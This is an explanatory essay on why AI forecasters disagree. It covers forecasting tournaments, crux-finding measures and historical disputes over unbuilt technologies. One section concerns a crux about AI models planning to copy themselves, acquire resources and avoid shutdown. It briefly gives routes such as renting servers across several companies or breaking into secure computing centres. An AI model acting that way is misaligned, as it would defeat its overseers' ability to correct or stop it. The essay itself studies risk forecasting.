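In the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a policy researcher describes a familiar moment in conversations about AI, when someone says "You don't get it" and then has to explain an entire worldview. Fisher and Severini tried to identify what such worldviews contain, and found that every forecast of AI's long-term effects relies on assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period to consider, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

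People disagree about what intelligence is. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu complains that people confuse intelligence with pursuing goals independently, which plants and insects also do. He thinks intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings, and that AI companies may be building a distorted version. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to one coherent thing. Someone who agrees with Bender may find the claim "AI will do every job" too confused to have a probability.

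However, a growth forecast doesn't need a theory of the mind, because if machines do the work, output rises whether or not they understand what they are doing. Beliefs about intelligence matter to the forecast only when they imply a limit on what machines can do. Fisher and Severini quote Acemoglu, who proposed such a limit in 2024. He wrote that when there is no good information about what result is wanted, AI has to learn from how people act and so will not outperform them. AI's recent success with famous mathematics problems doesn't test this claim, because a computer can check a proof. Management and design would be better tests. So part of what looks like a philosophical disagreement can be tested with evidence.

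The choice of period is harder to settle. Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a trend of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang. The calculation with Laplace's rule showed that the choice matters, but we can't tell from the record itself how much of it to use.

Kurzweil also has a long-running dispute with the forecaster Theodore Modis about the path of technology, although much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the data, and Modis sees S-curves that have yet to level off. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is

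r × (1 − N ÷ K)

where r is the initial growth rate, N is the current level and K is the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is only 5% slower than on an exponential curve, and few real measurements are precise enough to show the difference. By the time the slowdown is obvious, a forecast of it is much less useful. Guessing the ceiling early is risky too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72% of the population, though he described the result as notional. US internet use has since reached about 92%.

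Fisher and Severini conclude that none of these questions can be settled by scientific proof, and that people who expect artificial general intelligence soon have the heavier burden because they need favourable answers to all three. This overstates the difficulty. Modis's ceiling was a claim about a technology's path, and later data showed it was too low. Transformative AI also doesn't require endless exponential growth, since an S-curve that levels off well above human ability would be enough. But if people settle these questions before they look at any evidence about AI, arguing over the latest test scores won't address the source of their disagreement.

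### Aumann's agreement theorem

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew of a mathematical result that seems to rule out disagreements like theirs. Yudkowsky remarked that "disagreement is not allowed" between them. He also said that if they disagreed anyway, it would be more surprising for the intuitions behind the disagreement to be easy to put into words than hard.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem applies to two people who have the same prior and use Bayes' rule to update it on what each learns privately. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that the two people must also have common knowledge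 that both are rational.

A simple case shows why this works. Ana and Ben both start at 20%, or odds of 1:4. Ana sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes her to 50%. Ben sees independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of ½, which takes him to odds of 1:8, or 11%. They then tell each other their probabilities and nothing else. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and include it:

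1:4 × 4 × ½ = 1:2

Ana and Ben both arrive at 33% without explaining anything. If Ben didn't know Ana's prior, he would learn much less from her 50%, because she might have seen strong evidence or simply started with a high prior.

Real forecasters fall short of every assumption. Bostrom and colleagues find the assumption of identical priors especially doubtful, and note that it is hard to make people's honest probabilities common knowledge. Published forecasts help, but they are often vague, like Erdil's "maybe" 10–20%, or refer to different events. Nobody applies Bayes' rule perfectly to everything they have learned.

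Different priors may not fully justify a disagreement. One of the Hanson posts that Panickssery collected is called *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If that is right, when two people have different priors, at least one of them is being unreasonable. Clancy's "starting beliefs" also reflect a lifetime of evidence, so they aren't priors in the strict sense. Perhaps the sceptic at 5% and the technologist at 25% would have agreed before their careers began. If so, each should treat the other's figure as a summary of experience they lack, as Ana and Ben did.

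In practice, forecasters with different intuitions don't defer to each other, because neither trusts the other to have drawn the right lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition explain why such trust is hard to earn. Nobody has a record of forecasting transformative AI, whereas a fire commander can point to years of results.

### Motives and loyalties

Many people explain the stalemate less charitably, by saying that the other side believes what suits it. Fisher and Severini give several examples. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed people who warn about AI as naive or self-interested, including chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, have traced enthusiasm for AI to a political ideology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks optimists and pessimists differ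 mainly in temperament, and attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) recommends reading about AI developers' "mythologies", including Ted Chiang's suggestion that the idea of a godlike AI distracts engineers from their unease about concentrated power.

Loyalties and temperament clearly have some effect. Kahneman and Klein agreed on most of the substance but found that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed. Each man's colleagues mostly shared his attitude and reinforced it. If this can happen to two psychologists who study judgment, it can happen to forecasters who own shares in an AI company or have built a reputation on doubting the hype.

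If motive explained most of the disagreement, forecasts should follow employers closely. They do to some extent, and Cunningham could sort growth forecasts into those of AI insiders and those of economists, but there are conspicuous exceptions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* that he expected growth of 3–5% rather than 20–30%. Erdil and Matthew Barnett called themselves the two poles of Epoch AI's internal forecasts when both worked at that small organisation. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind and still expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Despite these few exceptions, forecasts could still follow employers on average, but that wouldn't prove that jobs shape beliefs, because beliefs also affect who joins the field.

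A suspected motive justifies giving less weight to what someone says. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would announce that AI is about to transform the economy if it were true, and a 60% chance if it were not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a disinterested expert would say the same thing with chances of 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3. A motive doesn't matter for a measurement or calculation that other people can repeat. Since each side can find motives for the other's claims, both can discount what they hear and keep their views.

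Suspicion also changes what people want from an argument. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker, who doubts that AI is as dangerous as Alexander thinks, declined because he considered live debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He also denied having made personal attacks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates. He explained that he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, not to find the truth. He wrote that he would respond to Pinker's arguments "out of obligation".

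## Experiments in getting forecasters to persuade each other

Public debate gives neither side much reason to change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this in two experiments by recruiting capable people who disagreed about AI, offering them money, and having them discuss their reasons for weeks or months. Most of the disagreement remained after both experiments.

### The 2022 tournament

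The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances that AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to human survival.

Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later moved into mixed teams, where they had to discuss their reasons with the other side. At the end, each team read another team's written summary. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

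Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say and for sharing persuasive arguments. These prizes encouraged people to argue well but gave them no particular reason to be open to persuasion.

The two groups moved further apart on explosive growth. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of a year of growth above 15% before 2100 fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median expert's stayed at 25%. The gap grew only from 20 to 22.5 percentage points, but the expert's odds went from 6.3 times the superforecaster's to 13 times.

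The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concluded in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group had persuaded the other much, although the two often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but both dates were too late.

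Several readers blamed the tournament's design. Alexander thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that team discussion faded over the months. If they were right, a better-run debate should have produced more agreement.

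### A smaller, more intensive debate

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work out questions and methods together. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

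The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

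| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean risk at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, which cut the ratio of the groups' odds from about 333 to 208. Little of this seems to have come from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned anything close to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

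Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their median rose but their mean fell, so it is unclear which way the group moved. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so nobody can tell how much difference the discussion made.

### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The simplest was that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other. To check this, they asked participants at the end for the best arguments on both sides.

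Each side could describe the other's arguments well. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed the same points when describing the sceptics' view. Sceptics could explain the concerned participants' arguments that AI was progressing quickly, that making it do what its designers intend is technically difficult, and that competition might make companies careless.

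The sceptics' summaries omitted a concerned participant's argument that survival, too, depends on many things going right. The survey quotes only one person making this point, so the omission may mean little, but it concerns the issue on which the groups later turned out to differ most deeply.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent reading list and spent less than half as many hours on the project. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern than of the reverse.

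### Measuring a crux

The groups might instead have disagreed about what would happen in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 should narrow their disagreement. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, including a few that came in two versions. All but one close by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on the other four.

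For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these figures and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the answer was no. They then used two measures to compare the questions.

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. It is based on a scoring rule that gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If the right probability is p, a forecaster who says p instead of q can expect to gain

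D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose someone's present estimate is p, and that a yes would change it to p₁ and a no to p₀. If the chance of a yes is c, the value of information is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

In one example from the study, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the risk to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so the value of information is

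0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to this person. The crux is worth about 5% of that, roughly the same as the best question for the median concerned participant. Its value is low because the person sees an 80% chance that the answer will be no, which would change the estimate by less than five points. A yes could lower it from 25% to 6%.

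Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to

(a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

This multiplies the gap in points by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so it takes account of both ways of measuring a disagreement. The value of discrimination is

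disagreement now − (w × disagreement after a yes + (1 − w) × disagreement after a no)

where w is a compromise between the two people's chances of a yes, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that they can expect to disagree less after the answer, and a negative one that they can expect to disagree more.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven.

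In the median pair, the researchers call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael. This table shows how the answer would affect them.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| After a yes (22% likely) | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| After a no (78% likely) | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

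Weighting the last two rows by their probabilities gives an expected disagreement of 0.466, about 5% below the present figure. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall of 1.2 percentage points. Weighting the percentage-point gaps directly gives a fall of about one point.

The table also shows why the effect is so small. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can expect to converge only because a no is more likely and would make Yael a little less worried. Yael's odds of a catastrophe are about 148 times Blake's. A yes would multiply Yael's odds by 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1, and a no would reduce Yael's by about a fifth, so neither would come close to closing the gap.

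Blake was less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if the question resolved yes, but thought that only 1% likely. Very low estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds, because their present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. And the question covers fewer than eight of the 77 years to 2100.

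Members of the concerned group also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had expected. Others would be reassured if evaluators detected these abilities by 2030, while there might still be time to respond.

A much better crux is possible in principle. In another of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't, but Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Finding out whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, or they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because two people can agree on what an event would mean and still have to wait to find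 out whether it happens. In 2023 nobody found a question like Alice and Bob's for the two groups.

METR's question can remain open until 31 December 2030. METR's reports of November 2026 covered other matters, such as how much AI speeds up research and how long a task it can complete. Most of the expected convergence depends on the answer being no, which can't be final before the deadline, so the groups may have to wait until then to see it. A yes could come sooner, but people may dispute it. An AI might count as avoiding deactivation if it rents servers from several companies, so that one copy survives when another is shut down, or if it breaks into secure computing centres, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that an AI could have all three abilities "but only barely".

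### What each side wanted to know

Other questions mattered a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. The table gives median answers to some of them. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk after a yes: sceptics | Risk after a yes: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
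| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.0% | 28% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| Experts find a solution in principle to controlling AI's goals | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |
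| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

For each group, the most informative question closing by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not change their estimate at all if those researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone find the evidence, because such a question doesn't identify what would persuade those people.

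Some popular topics were poor cruxes. Whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year had no value of information for the median member of either group, partly because many participants didn't think growth was very informative about danger.

AI has already solved one of the Millennium Problems, which settles the mathematics question. Sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had. By the participants' own estimates, the answer should have changed very little, and the median pair expected to disagree slightly more once they knew it.

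The only question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2071. The median sceptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%, and the highest sceptic forecast, 11%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. For the concerned group, this question was more informative than any that closed by 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. These views did not divide along group lines. Some participants reasoned that AI this useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it. Forecasters could therefore come to agree about AI's economic effects and still disagree about the danger.

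### Agreement over a thousand years

Disagreements about the more distant future explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they differed greatly over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

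The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. AI might still be unable to do a long tail of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical abilities might lag behind cognitive ones. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of this at about 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%.

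Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years almost agree, and the researchers take this as substantial evidence that much of the dispute is about timing.

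The near-agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the survey lengthened the period and widened the range of outcomes together. The wider range accounts for much of the agreement even before 2100. For that period, the groups were within a factor of five on the whole set of outcomes, but they gave 12% and 0.02% for AI deliberately causing human extinction, a factor of 600. Forecasts for the year 3000 are also very far from demonstrated facts. Still, the answers undermine the idea that these sceptics considered powerful AI impossible or harmless, and one wrote that a 1% risk would be high.

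### Different habits of reasoning

The fourth explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of specific events rarely happen. Concerned participants more often started from what happened to other species after humans appeared. Both groups multiplied the chances of the steps needed to depart from a default outcome, which was survival for the sceptics and disaster for the concerned participants.

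Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everybody or that people would keep living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

The groups also differed in what they counted as good evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The sceptics' answers to METR's question fit this pattern, since the median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold after a demonstration.

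This explanation has the weakest support of the four. The researchers based it on patterns in what people wrote. They didn't measure anyone's general reasoning habits or test whether the same people would divide the same way over another subject. The explanation is appealing partly because it accounts for whatever the other three leave unexplained. The researchers also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part, but 22 people are too few to tell.

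### Recruitment, funding and unstable answers

The researchers picked people who already disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how far AI researchers and forecasters disagree in general. They left out people with intermediate views, who might have been easier to persuade.

Open Philanthropy, which was already worried about AI risk, funded the study. Its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group and suggested some of the sceptics' reading, and the organisation supplied one of the visiting experts. It therefore had considerable influence over how the sceptics encountered the case for concern, which makes a weak presentation of that case a less likely explanation for the stalemate. It is less clear that the concerned group heard the best case for scepticism.

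With 11 people on each side, the exact ranking of most questions means little. The answers could also be unstable. The researchers asked twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. The first figure was well above the group's original estimate, and the second was slightly below it.

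People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because governments were giving AI more attention. If their other predictions were equally unreliable, the best crux could be worth much more or much less than 5%.

### Adversarial collaborations in other fields

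Scientists in other fields rarely abandon their views after an adversarial collaboration either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the answers of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough.

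These scholars could design and run experiments, which gave them an important advantage over the AI forecasters. Even so, new data usually showed that each side was right in some circumstances. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anybody entirely change their mind, but thought the results so far had not justified such a change.

The 34% is not directly comparable with the AI study, where 15 of the 22 forecasters (about 68%) changed their beliefs if any revised estimate counts as a change. Most of those changes were small, and some were away from agreement. The 34% also probably overstates how well the method works, because everyone who replied to Isch and colleagues had finished or nearly finished their project.

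Participants still valued the work. Of the 29 scholars, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under certain conditions. Most thought the research was better than their usual work, and several said that having to agree on methods beforehand exposed choices they would otherwise have made without noticing. The AI study had a similar benefit, since it showed that popular questions about growth were poor cruxes.

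A test that both sides accept may miss what they most disagree about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes a project comparing theories of consciousness, explains that each theory has to make a prediction about every experiment, so the collaborators may settle for testing something peripheral. The AI forecasters faced a similar trade-off when they chose questions that would close by 2030. Those questions will have clear answers by then, but the dispute is mostly about AI that may not exist yet.

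### Finding cruxes with language models

The 2023 study took two months and well over a thousand hours of people's time to test 37 questions. Researchers have since begun to use AI for parts of this work. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, maps arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It sorts the premises behind each view into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. This could stop people from arguing about facts when they disagree about a definition. But a map of premises does not give the probabilities needed to calculate a crux's value, and a guest's strongest public argument may not be the reason they hold the belief.

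In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in an actual collaboration between psychologists who disagreed. Tetlock, who helped run the 2023 study of AI risk, was on the team. Psychologists can check an AI's suggestion by running an experiment, whereas a suggested crux about AI risk may take years to resolve.

A language model could also predict how each forecaster would answer hundreds of possible cruxes, so that people spent their time only on the most promising. But every crux depends on a forecast of the risk of catastrophe if some other event happens first, and AI forecasters have been weak at such conditional questions. Even a model that had perfectly predicted what the concerned participants would say about new policies in 2023 would have ranked those questions too low, because several of those participants later changed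 their minds for reasons they hadn't expected to matter.

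## How earlier disputes about unbuilt technologies ended

The forecasters in those experiments could not check their views against a finished case, but people have argued in much the same way about other unbuilt machines, and some of those arguments are over. In *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) described two ways of wrongly dismissing a technology. In a failure of nerve, critics have all the facts they need to see that it can work but won't accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the most important facts are still undiscovered, and critics don't allow that they might exist. Clarke accused the astronomer Simon Newcomb of a failure of nerve about flight and the physicist Ernest Rutherford of a failure of imagination about atomic energy.

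### Powered flight

Newcomb thought that no combination of known materials, engines and forces could make a practical machine for carrying people long distances through the air. According to Today in Science History, his essay first appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

His main argument was about size. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a larger copy should find it harder to stay up. The arithmetic is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. The double-sized machine can support itself by flying v times as fast, where

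4 × v² = 8, so v ≈ 1.41

The real difficulty is power, because holding up eight times the weight at 1.41 times the speed takes about 11 times as much. Newcomb estimated that the larger engine would supply less than eight times as much. A machine big enough to carry a person therefore needed an engine with a higher ratio of power to weight, which engineers could measure in a workshop.

In his September 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb also said that flight would need a new metal. A sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tons, which is nearly light enough, but it would bend. The Wrights managed with wood, cloth and wire because they got stiffness by bracing two wings against each other.

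Newcomb had overlooked several demonstrated facts. He expected the first successful flyer to carry nothing heavier than an insect, although Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model, weighing about 11 kg, had flown roughly a kilometre in 1896. He saw no good way to land, although glider pilots had been landing for years. The engineer Octave Chanute, who helped develop those gliders, insisted in *Chanute Experiments* on using full-sized machines with a person aboard, because models seldom fly the same way twice.

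Clarke's charge that Newcomb suffered a failure of nerve is therefore mostly fair. But Newcomb had some evidence for his view, since Langley's full-sized flying machine had crashed into the Potomac two weeks before the essay came out.

Evidence other than a finished aeroplane could have settled most of this dispute. The Wrights had tested control and landing in hundreds of glides and measured lift in a wind tunnel. They calculated that they needed about eight horsepower from an engine of no more than 90 kg, and the one they built gave about twelve. Petrol engines in general were getting lighter, as Chanute noted in The Popular Science Monthly (1904). But few people had seen the Wrights' data, and many doubted even the flights until Wilbur Wright flew in public in France in 1908.

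### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reasons. The year before, two colleagues had split lithium atoms with fast protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

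Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and thought of a way round this. Physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932, and because it has no electric charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 but didn't know of any element that would do this.

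Leo Szilard spent several years looking for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his chain-reaction patent in secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann sent a journal the results that revealed the fission of uranium.

Clarke called the discovery of fission wholly unexpected and wrote that no scientist could have predicted the atomic bomb or the reactor that followed from it. But Szilard had described the chain reaction that both depend on before fission was discovered. Rutherford had wrongly treated the known reactions as the only possible ones. Szilard made an intuitive leap to another type of reaction, and he was lucky that an element turned out to behave that way.

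Physicists settled the dispute in stages, mostly before they had a reactor. In spring 1939, several teams found that each fission releases about two or more neutrons on average. The remaining question was how many of these would go on to cause another fission. Physicists call the average number k. If a thousand neutrons start the process, the next generations contain

1,000 × k, 1,000 × k², 1,000 × k³ …

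A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If there are 1,000 neutrons at the start, about five are left after 50 generations when k is 0.9, and about 117,000 when k is 1.1. Enrico Fermi's group estimated k from piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a reaction, and by the summer of 1942 their estimate for a large enough pile was above 1. The first reactor, which the group started that December, confirmed the estimate.

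### Molecular assemblers

K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that people could build molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would make almost anything by guiding molecules into position one reaction at a time. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, replied in 2001 that this was impossible for two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to hold them would not fit in the space. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them.

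Drexler answered in open letters in 2003 that his design had no such fingers. It would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as the ribosomes in living cells do when they build proteins. Smalley pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials, which don't include steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that his machines would work without water or enzymes.

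Both could cite some demonstrated facts, including living cells and two experiments. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, and in 1999 a Cornell team used a microscope tip to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. Neither experiment came close to producing a machine that could build another machine.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and Smalley died in 2005, so his argument with Drexler ended unresolved. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates or speeds such systems might achieve, and recommended experiments. Those experiments could settle much of the dispute without a finished assembler. Finding that machines could place only a few kinds of atom, however they were designed, would support Smalley, while a range that kept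 growing would support Drexler.

Clarke's categories don't help judge a dispute until its outcome is known. Historians may accuse Smalley of a failure of nerve if assemblers eventually work, but he will have been right if they never do.

### Early AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs had already demonstrated abilities that were striking for the time. One that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic, and another had learned to play a decent game of draughts. Simon made an intuitive leap from a few tightly defined problems to all human work.

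In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, which programmers could not write down as rules. He compared early successes in AI to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

Machines still couldn't do all human work by the 1985 deadline, so Dreyfus was right about the date. There had been earlier signs that he would be. In the late 1950s Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none was. In 1966 a US government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. These results were good evidence that twenty years was too short, though they couldn't show that machines would never do all human work.

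Dreyfus was less accurate about what computers could eventually do. He lost a game to a chess program in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion thirty years later. His argument about written rules applied well to the programs of the 1960s but applies less well to today's models, which learn from examples and pick up many patterns that nobody wrote down.

Simon expected too much, so neither of the failures Clarke described fits him. Clarke thought that too much imagination was much rarer than too little, but he showed too much himself in a talk around 1970, when he said that machines more intelligent than humans would probably exist by 2001.

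### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

These four disputes are famous, and that makes them a poor sample. Suppose people make 1,000 bold predictions about new technologies and only 5% come true. Suppose also that half of the correct ones become famous, because somebody builds the device and historians look back for whoever foresaw it, while only 1% of the wrong ones do. The famous predictions then consist of

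1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 25 correct ones

1,000 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 9.5 wrong ones

Among the famous cases, 72% of predictions came true, compared with only 5% overall, so a reader who knows only those cases will overestimate how often such predictions succeed. Sceptics also seem to have been wrong more often than they were, because people remember the experts who called a successful technology impossible.

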